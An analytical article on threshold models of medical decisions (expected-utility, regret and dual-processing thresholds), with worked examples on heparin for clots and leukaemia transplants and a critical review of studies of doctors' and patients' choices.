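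They overlook this when they analyze the cancer trial. They accept a finding only if its probability is above both the expected-utility threshold and the acceptable-regret threshold. In the worst case, with a tolerance of 10%, the finding fails because its probability is 80%, below the acceptable-regret threshold of 86%. Accepting it has an expected regret of 0.2 × 12, or 2.4 points, which is above the limit of 1.7. But rejecting it has an expected regret of 0.8 × 17, or 13.6 points, more than five times as much.

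Continuing the trial is a better response, since it could make the finding more certain. But some of the new patients would get radiotherapy alone, which is probably the worse treatment. R0 doesn't help to decide whether the extra evidence justifies giving them that treatment, which is a question for expected utility.

The limit can change the choice if it applies to felt regret. The earlier doctor, who felt harm from acting twice as strongly, might have a patient with a 30% chance of a clot. Giving heparin has an expected regret of 3.5 points, which she feels as 7, while withholding it has an expected and felt regret of 5.25. If she can tolerate at most 6 points of felt regret, she has to withhold the drug, and the patient loses 1.75 points of expected utility.

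## The dual-processing threshold

A doctor may calculate that heparin is worthwhile at a 22% chance of a clot and still feel that giving it would be a mistake. The earlier models use either the evidence on benefit and harm or the doctor's regret. The dual-processing threshold, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues published in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, combines the two.

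The dual-processing threshold takes its name from the theory that people think in two ways. Type 1 processes are fast, automatic and often emotional. Type 2 processes are slow and deliberate, and can follow the rules of logic and probability. A doctor who glances at a breathless patient and thinks of a clot is using type 1 processes, while one who adds up risk factors and looks up bleeding rates is using type 2.

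In the 2012 paper, type 1 processes include emotion, inborn reactions to danger, things people learn without noticing, and skills that once took effort but have become automatic. A doctor who follows a guideline out of habit is therefore relying on type 1 processes, even though the experts who wrote the guideline used type 2.

### Mukherjee's model

In 2010 Kanchan Mukherjee proposed a formula for how the two types of process combine when someone values a risky option:

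γ × (average felt value of the possible outcomes) + (1 − γ) × k × (expected utility)

The weight on type 1 processes, γ (gamma), runs from 0 to 1, and the constant k puts the two parts on the same scale. Type 2 processes weight each outcome by its probability, while type 1 processes give every possible outcome the same weight, however likely it is.

This assumption draws on experiments by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich, in which people judging things that evoked emotion responded mainly to whether something was present and much less to how much of it there was. Researchers still disagree about whether strong emotion makes people ignore probabilities or only distorts the weight they give them.

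The model explains why someone might buy the earlier lottery ticket, which costs $1 and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying $1,000. If γ is 0.1, k is 1, and the felt value of money is its square root, the ticket is worth 0.1 × (31.6 + 0)/2 + 0.9 × 1, or about 2.5, while keeping the dollar is worth 1. The person buys because a tiny chance of winning feels like an even one, whereas Bell attributed the purchase to the expected regret of missing the jackpot.

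Equal weighting also produces event-splitting effects. In the earlier bet that pays 15 with a 60% chance, the prize is one of two outcomes, so it gets half the weight in the type 1 average. Splitting the winning event into two columns, each paying 15, makes the prize two of the three outcomes and raises its weight to two thirds.

Mukherjee's formula assumes that people add the two valuations together. Schneider (2016), in *Dual Process Utility Theory*, offers a justification based on the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about combining the preferences of a group. Suppose each process has consistent expected-utility preferences, the person as a whole also maximises expected utility, and the person prefers any option that both processes favour. The person's valuation must then be a weighted average of the two processes' valuations.

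But a process that weights all possible outcomes equally doesn't maximise expected utility, so the theorem doesn't apply to Mukherjee's version of type 1. Schneider also cites proofs that this kind of argument can't be used to combine preferences that depart from expected utility. The weighted average in the medical model is therefore an assumption, though a simple one.

### Deriving the dual-processing threshold

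A patient either has the disease or doesn't, so type 1 processes give each possibility a weight of one half. B1 is the felt benefit of treatment (the doctor's regret of omission), and H1 is the felt harm (her regret of commission). B2 and H2 are the benefit and harm according to the evidence.

For type 1 processes, the regret of treating is H1/2 and the regret of not treating is B1/2, so the advantage of treating is:

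(B1 − H1) / 2

For type 2 processes, the advantage of treating is the usual difference in expected utility:

p·B2 − (1 − p)·H2

The 2012 paper sets k to 1. At the threshold, the weighted sum of the two advantages is zero:

γ(B1 − H1)/2 + (1 − γ)(p·B2 − (1 − p)·H2) = 0

Dividing by 1 − γ, and writing x for γ / (2(1 − γ)), gives:

p·B2 − (1 − p)·H2 = x(H1 − B1)

p = (H2 + x(H1 − B1)) / (B2 + H2)

If γ is 0, x is also 0 and the threshold equals the expected-utility threshold. Otherwise, it is higher if felt harm exceeds felt benefit and lower if felt benefit is larger. The effect grows quickly with γ, as x is 0.5 at γ = 0.5, 2 at γ = 0.8 and 4.5 at γ = 0.9.

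### Clots

The 2012 paper applies the formula to a doctor whose last patient with a clot bled badly after treatment. In the worst case for heparin, B2 is 17.5 percentage points and H2 is 5. Her felt harm exceeds her felt benefit by 10 points and γ is 0.77, so x is 1.674 and her threshold is:

(5 + 1.674 × 10) / 22.5 = 96.6%

This is close to the 95% that, according to the paper, most experts recommend. The table shows her threshold for other values of γ, and that of a colleague whose felt benefit is the larger by 10 points:

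| γ | Felt harm larger by 10 points | Felt benefit larger by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 74% | −30% |
| 0.77 | 97% | −52% |
| 0.8 | 111% | −67% |

The match with the experts' figure is weak evidence for the model. With a 10-point difference, the threshold lies between 95% and 100% only if γ is between about 0.766 and 0.778. Other combinations also put the threshold in that range, such as a γ of 0.5 and a difference of 33 points. Nobody measured γ or the difference in doctors who follow the 95% rule.

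A 10-point difference is also larger than it sounds. If the doctor's felt benefit is 17.5 points, as in the evidence, her felt harm is 27.5 points, five and a half times the evidence-based figure. The paper describes the harm as larger "by 10%", but a harm one-tenth larger than the benefit would be 19.25 points and would give her a threshold of 35%.

The 95% may have a simpler explanation. The paper supports the figure with three works on diagnosing clots, but doctors making a diagnosis can often order another test, an option the model excludes. Suppose a free and harmless test has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 95%. Under expected utility theory, a doctor should then treat without testing only if the chance of a clot is above 96%. Experts who want near certainty may want doctors to finish the tests before treating.

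### Stem-cell transplants

The paper's other example is the donor transplant for acute leukaemia, where B2 is 12 points, H2 is 16 and the expected-utility threshold is 57%. A doctor whose patient recently died during a transplant may judge that the next patient's risk is twice the published figure. With an H1 of 32 and a B1 of 12, her threshold is:

(16 + 20x) / 28

Her threshold reaches 100% when x is 0.6, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.55. At higher values of γ, she never recommends a transplant to a patient who might avoid a relapse without it. A doctor with better memories might halve his estimate of the harm to 8 points. His threshold falls to zero when γ is about 0.89, and at higher values he recommends a transplant to everyone.

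But the first doctor may be right about the risk. The trials enrolled carefully selected patients, so 32 points could be a better estimate for a frail patient. In that case the 32 points belong in H2, and the expected-utility threshold is 32 / (12 + 32), or 73%. She would still recommend a transplant to someone with an 80% chance of relapse. The model treats her estimate as a feeling, so it can turn a reasonable correction into a refusal to transplant at all.

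Feelings move the threshold even when they match the evidence. A doctor whose felt values for the transplant are 12 and 16 has a threshold above 57% for any γ above 0, and it reaches 100% when γ is 0.86. For heparin, felt values of 17.5 and 5 lower the threshold to zero when γ is 0.44. This happens because Type 1 processes treat disease and no disease as equally likely, and at even odds heparin is worth giving but the transplant isn't.

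### Problems with the formula

Thresholds below zero or above 100% are meaningful. A negative threshold means treating anyone who might have the disease, and one above 100% means treating only if the diagnosis is certain. Certainty is an exception because type 1 processes ignore impossible outcomes. For example, once a doctor knows that her patient has a clot, she can no longer regret treating a patient without one.

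This also creates a sudden jump at zero. A one-in-a-million chance of a clot has the same emotional effect as a 50% chance, but a zero chance has none. Few doctors' feelings are likely to change that abruptly.

The formula fails when γ is 1 because calculating x requires dividing by zero. In the equation before that division, the type 2 part disappears, so the doctor follows minimax regret with felt values, treating whenever B1 exceeds H1, whatever the probability of disease.

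The dual-processing threshold doesn't have to lie between the two thresholds it seems to combine. Suppose the evidence-based benefit is 9 points and the harm is 1 point, while the felt benefit is 2 points and the felt harm is 1 point. The expected-utility threshold is then 10% and the regret threshold is 33%. If a doctor's γ is 0.5, her dual-processing threshold is 5%, below both.

The reason is that type 1 processes in this model don't use the regret threshold at all. At a 10% chance of disease, type 2 processes are indifferent, and the larger felt benefit tips the balance towards treating. Whether the threshold rises or falls therefore depends only on which of B1 and H1 is larger. If type 1 processes took account of probability, the combined threshold would be:

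p = (γH1 + (1 − γ)H2) / (γ(B1 + H1) + (1 − γ)(B2 + H2))

This always lies between the other two, and here it is 15%. It would, however, give up the assumption that distinguishes Mukherjee's model.

Felt and evidence-based values must also be in the same units. Doctors rate regret from 0 to 100, while the evidence is in percentage points of survival or mortality. For the regret threshold this doesn't matter, because only the ratio of the two ratings counts, but the dual-processing threshold depends on the difference between them. The table shows three doctors considering heparin, each with a γ of 0.5:

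| Regret of omission | Regret of commission | Regret threshold | Dual-processing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 60% | 44% |
| 40 | 60 | 60% | 67% |
| 60 | 90 | 60% | 89% |

The doctors differ only in how strongly they use the scale. Mukherjee's constant k could convert between the two units, but only if someone measured it for each doctor. Setting k to 1 assumes that one point of regret equals one percentage point of mortality.

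The paper's derivation keeps the units consistent by raising the utility of each outcome to a power, m, between 0 and 1, and then taking the differences to get B1 and H1. For heparin, suppose the utilities are the chances of avoiding death or a dangerous bleed: 92.5% with treatment and 75% without it for a patient with a clot, and 95% with treatment and 100% without it for a patient with no clot. If m is 0.5, felt benefit is about 3.8 times felt harm, compared with 3.5 times in the evidence.

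This makes the doctor more inclined to treat. A single value of m below 1 magnifies differences between poor outcomes more than differences between good ones, so it can't represent a doctor who fears the bleed more than the clot. The 10-point difference in the example comes from outside the derivation. The paper does allow m to differ between outcomes, which could represent almost any feelings. Scarffe (2024), in *Supporting preventative medicine decisions*, notes that applications usually enter felt regrets directly instead of using m.

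### Equal weights

Another problem with assuming equal weights is that the result depends on how the doctor divides up the possibilities. "No clot" could mean pneumonia, a strained muscle, a panic attack or heart failure. If she thinks of these four separately, a clot is one possibility in five, and type 1 processes compare a regret of 17.5 for not treating with four regrets of 5 for treating. The four add up to 20, so her feelings favour withholding heparin. If she thinks only of "clot" and "no clot", they favour giving it, even though her estimate of the chance of a clot is the same.

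Scarffe objects that with equal weights, the model can't explain well why people with the same evidence choose differently. He points out that people who score equally well on a test of reflective thinking still disagree on divisive subjects such as vaccines, so some people's greater reliance on intuition can't be the whole explanation. He proposes replacing the equal weights with each person's own perception of the risks, which depends partly on cultural values.

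That change can reverse the effect of intuition. Suppose a doctor's felt values for heparin match the evidence and γ is 0.5. Her threshold falls below zero if a clot feels 50% likely, but rises to 34% if it feels 10% likely. The revised model is more realistic, but it can't predict anything until perceived risk is measured too. Scarffe demonstrated the model with simulated decisions about vaccination against human papillomavirus, so it still needs a test on real choices.

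### Measuring γ

According to the 2012 paper, γ is likely to be higher when outcomes are emotionally charged, time is short, good data are hard to find or the doctor remembers a disaster. Clear figures on benefits and harms should lower it. However, the paper also states that one can't model all these influences directly.

Djulbegovic and colleagues needed a number for each doctor when they tested the model on 41 participants in 2014. They calculated γ from the distance between the doctor's two thresholds:

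γ = (expected-utility threshold − regret threshold) / expected-utility threshold

If the result was 1 or more, they set γ to 1. The formula seems to be missing absolute-value bars. Without them, γ is negative whenever the regret threshold is the higher of the two. Suppose B2 and H2 are both 10 points, and a doctor rates her regret at 40 for omission and 60 for commission. Her regret threshold is 60%, so γ is −0.2 and her dual-processing threshold is 42%, which means that her greater fear of causing harm makes her more willing to treat.

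*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) uses the absolute difference instead. This makes γ 0.2 and the threshold 63%, which is at least in the right direction.

The 2015 definition also gives a γ of 1, where the formula fails, whenever the regret threshold is at least twice the expected-utility threshold. For heparin, a doctor who rates both errors equally has a regret threshold of 50%, while the evidence gives an expected-utility threshold of 22.2%, so her γ is 1. Because B1 equals H1, type 1 processes also favor neither option, and the model gives no recommendation at any probability. If her γ were even slightly below 1, her threshold would be 22.2%.

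A milder case shows how the definition and the threshold formula can work against each other. Suppose a doctor rates omission at 40 and commission at 20. Her regret threshold for heparin is 33%, which is half as high again as 22.2%, so γ is 0.5. Her dual-processing threshold is then:

(5 + 0.5 × (20 − 40)) / 22.5 = −22%

Her regret threshold is higher than the expected-utility threshold, yet the model predicts that she will treat everyone who might have a clot.

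Above all, the definition measures disagreement between feeling and evidence rather than reliance on feeling. A doctor who never calculates gets a γ of 0 if her feelings happen to match the evidence, while one who always follows the calculation despite strong feelings can get a γ of 1. The definition does have the advantage of leaving researchers no free parameter to adjust after seeing a doctor's choices. But a better measure of reliance on feeling would use something other than the regret ratings, such as how much a doctor's choices change under time pressure.

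### Adding a test

In 2015, Tsalatsanis and colleagues extended the model to doctors who can order a test. A test can find or miss a disease, and can clear or wrongly flag a healthy patient. Type 1 processes give these four results equal weight, so testing feels halfway between treating and not treating, minus any felt harm from the test. Someone who relied on type 1 processes alone would never have a reason to test, because at least one of the other two options would always feel as good or better.

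With sensitivity S and specificity Sp, and with T1 and T2 as the felt and evidence-based harm of the test, their two thresholds simplify to:

- testing rather than doing nothing: p = ((1 − Sp)H2 + T2 + (x/2)(H1 − B1 + 4T1)) / (S·B2 + (1 − Sp)H2)
- treating rather than testing: p = (Sp·H2 − T2 + (x/2)(H1 − B1 − 4T1)) / ((1 − S)B2 + Sp·H2)

For the harmless clot test described earlier, expected utility theory favours testing when the chance of a clot is between about 6% and 70%. A doctor whose felt harm is 10 points larger than her felt benefit, and whose γ is 0.5, tests only when the chance is at least 21% and never treats without testing. If her felt benefit is 10 points larger instead, she tests at any chance above zero and treats without testing from 26%. The model can therefore predict both too much testing and too little.

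Tsalatsanis and colleagues illustrate the extension with a 66-year-old man who may have prostate cancer. His doctor can wait, order a biopsy or go straight to surgery. Surgery saves up to 10 patients in 100 with cancer and kills 0.4, and a biopsy kills 0.09. For a biopsy with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 94%, they report expected-utility thresholds of 0% for the biopsy and 21% for surgery, and say that no physician or patient would agree with such advice.

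Their formulas actually give 1.3% and 16%. They get the published figures by leaving out the harm of the biopsy. They then replace deaths from surgery with erectile dysfunction, which affects 37% of patients, and report 21% and 49%. The second figure should be 96%. It can't be 49%, because with those inputs surgery is worse than doing nothing unless the chance of cancer is at least 79%.

A larger problem is that the first calculation ignores erectile dysfunction and the second counts it as equal to death. Expected utility theory allows any weight in between. If each case counted as 5% of a death and were added to the deaths from surgery, the thresholds would be about 3% for a biopsy and 58% for surgery. So the example shows only that a doctor has to ask how much the patient would mind erectile dysfunction, not that the theory must be supplemented with type 1 processes.

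The guideline they cite isn't a good comparison either. They derive its 48% threshold for a biopsy from a Gleason score, which pathologists assign by examining biopsy tissue, so a doctor can't use the score to decide whether to do a biopsy.

Under expected utility theory, the treatment threshold falls below the testing threshold whenever a test is harmful enough, although Tsalatsanis and colleagues say that their model allows this and expected utility theory doesn't. If the biopsy killed 0.35 patients in 100, the thresholds in the first calculation would be 4.3% for testing and 1.5% for treating, so nobody should have a biopsy.

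They are right that a test's accuracy doesn't affect whether type 1 processes raise or lower a threshold, but wrong to conclude that false positives don't matter. Reducing the specificity of the clot test from 80% to 50% raises the expected-utility threshold for testing from 6% to 14%, even when the calculation leaves out feelings.

### How the two types interact

In Mukherjee's model, both types of process run at once, and every choice reflects a mixture of them. Many psychologists instead think that type 1 processes produce a quick answer, which type 2 processes then accept or override. In a "toggle" version of the theory, people switch back and forth between the two types.

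These views make different predictions about whom a doctor treats. The 2012 paper claims to reconcile them because a threshold turns a mixture of valuations into a definite choice to treat or not, but any theory of choice ends in a definite choice. Suppose the doctor with a 97% threshold sees a series of patients who each have a 60% chance of a clot. If she mixes the two valuations, she withholds heparin from all of them. If she switches between the valuations and uses type 1 processes 77% of the time, she treats about 23%. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving the same doctor many similar cases.

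### The dispute over dual-process theory

Some psychologists doubt that thinking divides into two types. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories were too vague to test properly, and that the features they group, such as speed, emotion and lack of awareness, don't reliably occur together. David Melnikoff and John Bargh made the second argument again in 2018. An experienced driver, for example, may brake quickly and effortlessly but on purpose.

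Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich answered critics in 2013 by saying that most of these features are typical rather than defining. They define type 2 processes by the use of working memory and the ability to reason about imagined situations. Type 1 processes, in their account, run on their own without working memory.

That definition weakens the case for assigning regret to type 1. To anticipate regret, a doctor has to imagine what would have happened if she had acted differently. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2018), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, describe regret as a link between intuitive and effortful processes. If so, the model's B1 and H1 come partly from deliberation, and γ doesn't separate the two types cleanly.

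Wim De Neys has challenged the idea that correct answers to problems of logic and probability must come from deliberation. People who can solve such problems often get them right even in experiments that leave no time to deliberate. In 2023 he proposed that intuition can produce several competing answers, and that people start to deliberate when none is clearly stronger. An experienced doctor's intuition may also respond to how likely a clot is, in which case the threshold model's equal weighting is wrong for the people it describes.

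When Rustichini (2008) reviewed the neuroeconomics debate in *Dual or unitary system?*, brain research hadn't settled whether decisions come from one system or two. He found evidence on both sides and thought one obstacle was the lack of a clear theoretical model of either position.

Doctors' thresholds alone can't show that two processes are at work, because a single process could produce the same thresholds. At the dual-processing threshold, p·B2 − (1 − p)·H2 equals x(H1 − B1), which doesn't depend on the probability of disease. A doctor who only calculates, but subtracts a fixed penalty of that size from the expected net benefit of every treatment, has the same threshold. For the doctor in the clot example, the penalty is 16.7 points, whether or not the patient has a clot.

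An experiment that varied how much doctors could deliberate would be more informative. If time pressure raises γ without changing B1 or H1, doctors who most fear causing harm should become less willing to treat, and those who most fear missing a disease should become more willing. A fixed cost of treatment gives no reason to expect this divergence.

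## How well the models predict doctors' and patients' choices

A review by Scarffe and colleagues found only one study that compared the dual-processing threshold with other thresholds using doctors' answers. In that study, in 2014, Djulbegovic and colleagues asked 41 people, all but two of them practising physicians, how they would treat six hypothetical patients. They compared each answer with the expected-utility, regret and dual-processing thresholds. Excluding the other two participants made no significant difference. The study did not vary how long the doctors could think.

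### Six hypothetical patients

Three of the patients might have had a lung clot, and three had acute leukaemia that might relapse. For each disease, one patient had a low ratio of benefit to harm, one an intermediate ratio and one a high ratio, and a higher ratio meant a lower threshold. Each patient with a possible clot had a 50% chance of having one. The leukaemia descriptions let a specialist infer whether a relapse was likely but didn't give a probability.

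Participants rated their regret over each possible mistake on the dual visual analogue scale. They also read the benefits and harms of treatment. Before the first patient with each disease, they read the probability above which expected utility theory favours treating. A model matched an answer if the participant treated a patient whose probability was at or above the model's threshold, or didn't treat one whose probability was below it.

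| Patient | Participants who would treat | Matches: expected utility | Matches: regret | Matches: dual-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot, intermediate | 40 (98%) | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Clot, high threshold | 16 (39%) | 16 | 31 | 30 |
| Clot, low threshold | 41 (100%) | 41 | 37 | 30 |
| Leukaemia, intermediate | 27 (66%) | 27 | 33 | 35 |
| Leukaemia, high threshold | 8 (20%) | 8 | 25 | 40 |
| Leukaemia, low threshold | 36 (88%) | 36 | 23 | 33 |
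| All 246 answers | 168 (68%) | 168 (68%) | 187 (76%) | 208 (85%) |

Fewer participants treated when the threshold was higher. Djulbegovic and colleagues take this as evidence that doctors use a threshold. It is good evidence that doctors weigh benefit against harm, but a threshold model also predicts that a doctor who withholds treatment at a low probability will give it at a higher one. The clot cases couldn't test this because the probability was always 50%.

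The dual-processing model had the most matches overall, but the fewest for the low-threshold clot patient, whom every participant treated. Across the three clot patients, the regret model had 106 matches out of 123, compared with 100 for the dual-processing model. The dual-processing model's overall lead came from the leukaemia patients, where it had 108 matches and the regret model had 81.

Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that this is because unfamiliar problems trigger type 2 processes, and 25 of the participants had never treated this leukaemia. If so, the expected-utility model, which represents only type 2 processes, should also have done better on leukaemia than on clots, but it did worse, with 71 matches against 97.

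The published odds ratios, which compare the models' odds of matching an answer, contain a mistake. The paper gives these figures for the dual-processing model:

- against expected utility: 1.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.67 to 4.08
- against regret: 2.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 2.77

An odds ratio normally lies at the midpoint of its interval on a logarithmic scale. That midpoint is 2.61 for the first interval and 1.75 for the second, so the two ratios appear to have been swapped. The raw counts, which give ratios of about 2.5 and 1.7, support this. The dual-processing model therefore outperformed expected utility by more than the paper states, and the regret model by less. The regret model's advantage over expected utility was of borderline significance (odds ratio 1.49, p = 0.056).

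### An uneven comparison

The expected-utility model had one threshold for each patient, which was always below that patient's probability of disease. It therefore predicted that everyone would treat all six patients, and it could not explain disagreements between doctors. The other two models used each participant's own regret ratings, so their predictions could differ from person to person.

These individual predictions may not have added much. Without using any ratings, one could predict that everyone treats the intermediate and low-threshold patients and nobody treats the high-threshold ones. This rule matches 202 of the 246 answers (82%), only six fewer than the dual-processing model. For the clot patients it matches 106, the same number as the regret model. The rule was chosen with hindsight, but its results suggest that the dual-processing model predicted choices better than expected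 utility mainly because most participants refused to treat the high-threshold patients, and much less because the model identified which participants would refuse.

The ratings also overlap with the answers they are supposed to predict. At a 50% chance of a clot, the regret threshold favours treatment whenever the doctor rates her regret of omission at least as high as her regret of commission, so asking her which mistake she would regret more is almost the same as asking whether she would treat.

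The ratings also measure more than regret. Djulbegovic and colleagues intended them to cover every benefit and harm the participant could foresee, so they may also reflect disagreement with the figures supplied, which expected utility theory can accommodate. Scarffe and colleagues found 16 articles on "hybrid" thresholds, many of which keep the expected-utility formula but let people weight the outcomes for themselves. A hybrid threshold would have been a fairer comparison in the 2014 study.

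Expected utility might still have predicted choices less well than the other models. In the earlier tuberculosis survey, using health professionals' own estimates moved the calculated threshold even further from the one they stated.

The dual-processing results also seem to contain an error. All 41 participants treated the low-threshold clot patient, and the regret model matched 37 of them, so those 37 must have rated omission at least as high as commission. With such ratings, type 1 processes can only lower the dual-processing threshold, and the expected-utility threshold was already at most 50%. The dual-processing model should therefore have matched at least 37 participants, but the paper reports 30.

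The paper's faulty formula for γ may be the cause. Correcting it would improve the model's result for this patient but could improve or worsen the others, so the total of 208 matches is uncertain.

### Did doctors reject the advice?

Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that miscalculation alone does not explain their participants' choices, because many went against the theory's recommendation after reading it, and 71% said they already knew the principles of decision analysis.

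However, participants got a numerical threshold only before the first patient with each disease. For the first clot patient, 40 of 41 made the choice that matched the threshold. For the high-threshold clot patient, they had to work out the new threshold themselves, so some of the 25 who withheld treatment may not have done the calculation. In the first leukaemia case, 14 participants withheld treatment after reading the threshold, but they had no figure for the chance of relapse to compare it with, and some may have thought the chance was below the threshold.

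A better test would give doctors both the threshold and the probability for every patient, then ask those who disagreed to explain why.

### Choosing between treatment and a hospice

The largest test of the regret model on real decisions involved 178 terminally ill patients who were choosing between hospice care and further treatment aimed at curing them or prolonging their lives. In *Eliciting regret improves decision making at the end of life*, Djulbegovic, Tsalatsanis and colleagues (2016) used a standard scale of how well seriously ill people function to estimate each patient's chance of dying. They told patients their prognosis and asked them to rate how much they would regret wrongly choosing either option. The model recommended hospice care if the chance of death was above the patient's regret threshold, and further treatment if it was below.

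Of the 178 patients, 151 (85%) agreed with the recommendation, and 128 (72%) made the choice that the model predicted. At least 23 patients therefore agreed with the recommendation but then chose the other option. This could be because their condition changed, their families disagreed, or they found it easier to agree with the recommendation in an interview than to act on it.

The 72% is hard to interpret without knowing how common each choice was. If 70% of the patients had continued treatment, someone who predicted that choice for everyone would have been right almost as often as the model. The study also reports a probability of close to 98% that patients would choose a hospice if they already leaned towards one and the model predicted it. But patients who already lean towards a hospice are likely to choose one anyway.

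The interview may also have changed the choices it was meant to predict. According to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network, 96% of the patients said the information helped them, and 90% said it influenced their decision. These results are encouraging for a decision aid, but they make the 72% a poor estimate of how well the model would predict the choices of patients who hadn't seen its advice. Researchers would need to compare these patients with similar ones who chose without the interview to find out whether it improves decisions, as the paper's title claims.

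The result also doesn't show whether these patients were trying to avoid regret. A patient who values time at home far more than a small chance of a longer life will rate a missed hospice referral as the worse mistake, but hospice would also have the higher expected utility for that patient. The study mainly supports using the rating scales as a quick way to find out what patients care about.

### How much regret patients tolerate

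Tsalatsanis and colleagues measured acceptable regret separately in their 2017 study of 48 terminally ill patients. Patients first rated how much they would regret wrongly accepting hospice care and how much they would regret continuing unnecessary treatment. After the patients heard estimates of their life expectancy, the interviewers asked how far they could tolerate each mistake. *Empirical Evaluation of the Acceptable Regret Model of Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Djulbegovic and Hozo, 2014), a report on the first 24 interviews, defined a hospice referral as wrong if the patient lived more than six months, and treatment as unnecessary if the patient died within six months.

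| | First 24 patients | All 48 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death above which a wrong hospice referral is tolerable (median) | 98% | 96% |
| Chance of death below which unnecessary treatment is tolerable (median) | 4% | 2.5% |
| Acceptable regret for a wrong hospice referral (mean) | 1.68 | 1.52 |
| Acceptable regret for unnecessary treatment (mean) | 1.27 | 2.10 |

The last two rows are apparently in points on the 0-to-100 regret scale, so most patients could tolerate very little regret over either mistake. The two means did not differ significantly (p = 0.68), and Tsalatsanis and colleagues conclude that patients feel similarly about the two mistakes.

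The data don't support such a strong conclusion. Answers ranged from 0 to 7.72 for the hospice error and from 0 to 23 for unnecessary treatment. With so much variation among 48 people, the average tolerance for one mistake could easily be twice that for the other. The first 24 patients seemed to tolerate the hospice error slightly more than unnecessary treatment, but the full group seemed to tolerate it slightly less.

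Acceptable regret can explain the experts' 95% rule for clots only if doctors are much stricter about treating than about withholding treatment. If these patients really were about equally strict about both, that counts against the explanation, although they were judging a different decision and were not doctors.

For a patient with a 60% chance of dying within six months, the median cut-offs make neither option tolerable. Tsalatsanis and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is why end-of-life choices are so hard. But the patient must still choose, and the cut-offs give no prediction when the chance of death is between 2.5% and 96%, where most difficult decisions will fall. The study therefore measures a limit for the acceptable-regret model but doesn't show that the limit can predict choices.

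The cut-offs may also be slightly wrong. The 2014 report cites the 2010 method for calculating them, which divides by too few patients. If the final study also used that method, the correct cut-offs are even closer to 0 and 100%, and so further apart.

### After a patient dies

Randomised experiments give better evidence than surveys that emotion affects doctors' choices, because ratings and choices in a survey can both reflect the same opinion. In *Risk as feelings in the effect of patient outcomes on physicians' future treatment decisions* (2012), Hemmerich, Elstein and colleagues had 132 surgeons and geriatricians treat simulated patients with an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. Surgery prevents a rupture but can also kill the patient, so doctors often monitor the aneurysm instead.

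The first simulated patient either died of a rupture while the doctor waited, died during or soon after surgery, or had a successful operation. All the doctors saw statistical guidelines on treatment. Doctors whose first patient had died of a rupture chose surgery significantly earlier for the next patient. In a separate experiment with 76 students, the simulated rupture raised anxiety.

One simulated death should barely change a doctor's estimate of the risk when she has statistics in front of her, so emotion is the more likely explanation. The direction of the effect also fits the study of football coaches, in which people expected more regret from a coach who changed nothing after a defeat. However, the student experiment measured anxiety rather than regret, and an anxious doctor might operate early even if she didn't expect to regret waiting.

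Hemmerich and colleagues also predicted that a death from surgery would make doctors operate later on the next patient, but their abstract reports an effect only for deaths during waiting. If deaths from surgery had no effect, doctors in this setting may react more strongly to harm from waiting than to harm from operating, which would be the opposite of omission bias.

In *The impact of perioperative adverse events on kidney transplant surgeons*, many surgeons described becoming more conservative immediately after an adverse event and later returning to a level of risk that reflected their confidence and the patient's needs. These are the surgeons' own accounts, but they suggest that how bad a harm feels can change within a short time. A regret threshold measured the day after a bad operation might therefore poorly predict what the same surgeon would do a few months later.

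### Doctors who are prone to regret

Some doctors may feel more regret than others over all their decisions. Yang, Hanoch and colleagues (2025), working independently of Djulbegovic's group, studied this in *Medical decision‐making under risk and uncertainty* with 96 British anaesthetists, who read about a low-risk, a medium-risk and a high-risk case and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to take each one. The low-risk case was an organ donor who was already brain-dead, and the high-risk case was a choking three-year-old who needed an emergency operation to open the airway.

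Anaesthetists who were more prone to regret were less willing to proceed. Willingness was about 3 points lower for each additional 10 points on a 100-point regret scale. When the analysis also included stress from uncertainty and attitudes to risk, the difference was about 2 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. Answers to the five regret questions were only weakly consistent with each other (reliability 0.56, where 1 is perfect).

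If the effect is real, the simple regret threshold can't explain it without a further assumption, because feeling both regrets more strongly leaves that threshold unchanged. Regret theory can explain it, and so can the dual-processing model if γ stays the same. But a general scale of regret doesn't measure whether an anaesthetist would feel worse about a death during surgery or about refusing to help, which both models require.

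The dual-processing model also assumes that regret represents intuitive thinking, but a survey of 221 doctors in Florida gives little support for this. In *Thinking Styles and Regret in Physicians*, Djulbegovic, Beckstead and colleagues (2015) found no significant correlation between regret and a preference for intuition (r = −0.14). Regret correlated most strongly with difficulty choosing among many options (r = 0.67). Among the 165 trainees, those who felt more regret tended to be less analytical (r = −0.42), but this was not true of the 56 senior doctors (r = −0.07).

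Doctors who were content with a "good enough" option tended to feel less regret, as one might expect if they set a limit on the regret they try to avoid. But the correlation was weak (r = −0.16) and was significant only without a correction for multiple comparisons. The survey also measured regret with a single question and included no questions about treatment choices, so it can't show that these doctors had different thresholds.

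Specialists may differ in which mistake they regret more. In *When to perform hepatic resection for intermediate-stage hepatocellular carcinoma*, Cucchetti, Djulbegovic and colleagues (2015) asked surgeons and liver specialists about three hypothetical patients with liver cancer. Each patient could have surgery or a treatment that delivers chemotherapy through an artery and blocks the tumour's blood supply. The doctors' preferences differed significantly, and Cucchetti and colleagues conclude that both groups can act according to the regret threshold model. But surgeons and liver specialists could also disagree for reasons that don't involve regret, because they have different skills, see different patients or expect different results from surgery.

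Much of the other research on regret among health workers concerns its effects on them rather than on their later decisions. For example, *Regret and Therapeutic Decisions in Multiple Sclerosis Care* describes a survey of 460 Swiss doctors and nurses in which those with more intense regret over a past event had worse insomnia and used more sleeping pills. Such studies confirm that regret over patients matters to health workers, but not that they choose treatments to avoid it.

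### How much testing there has been

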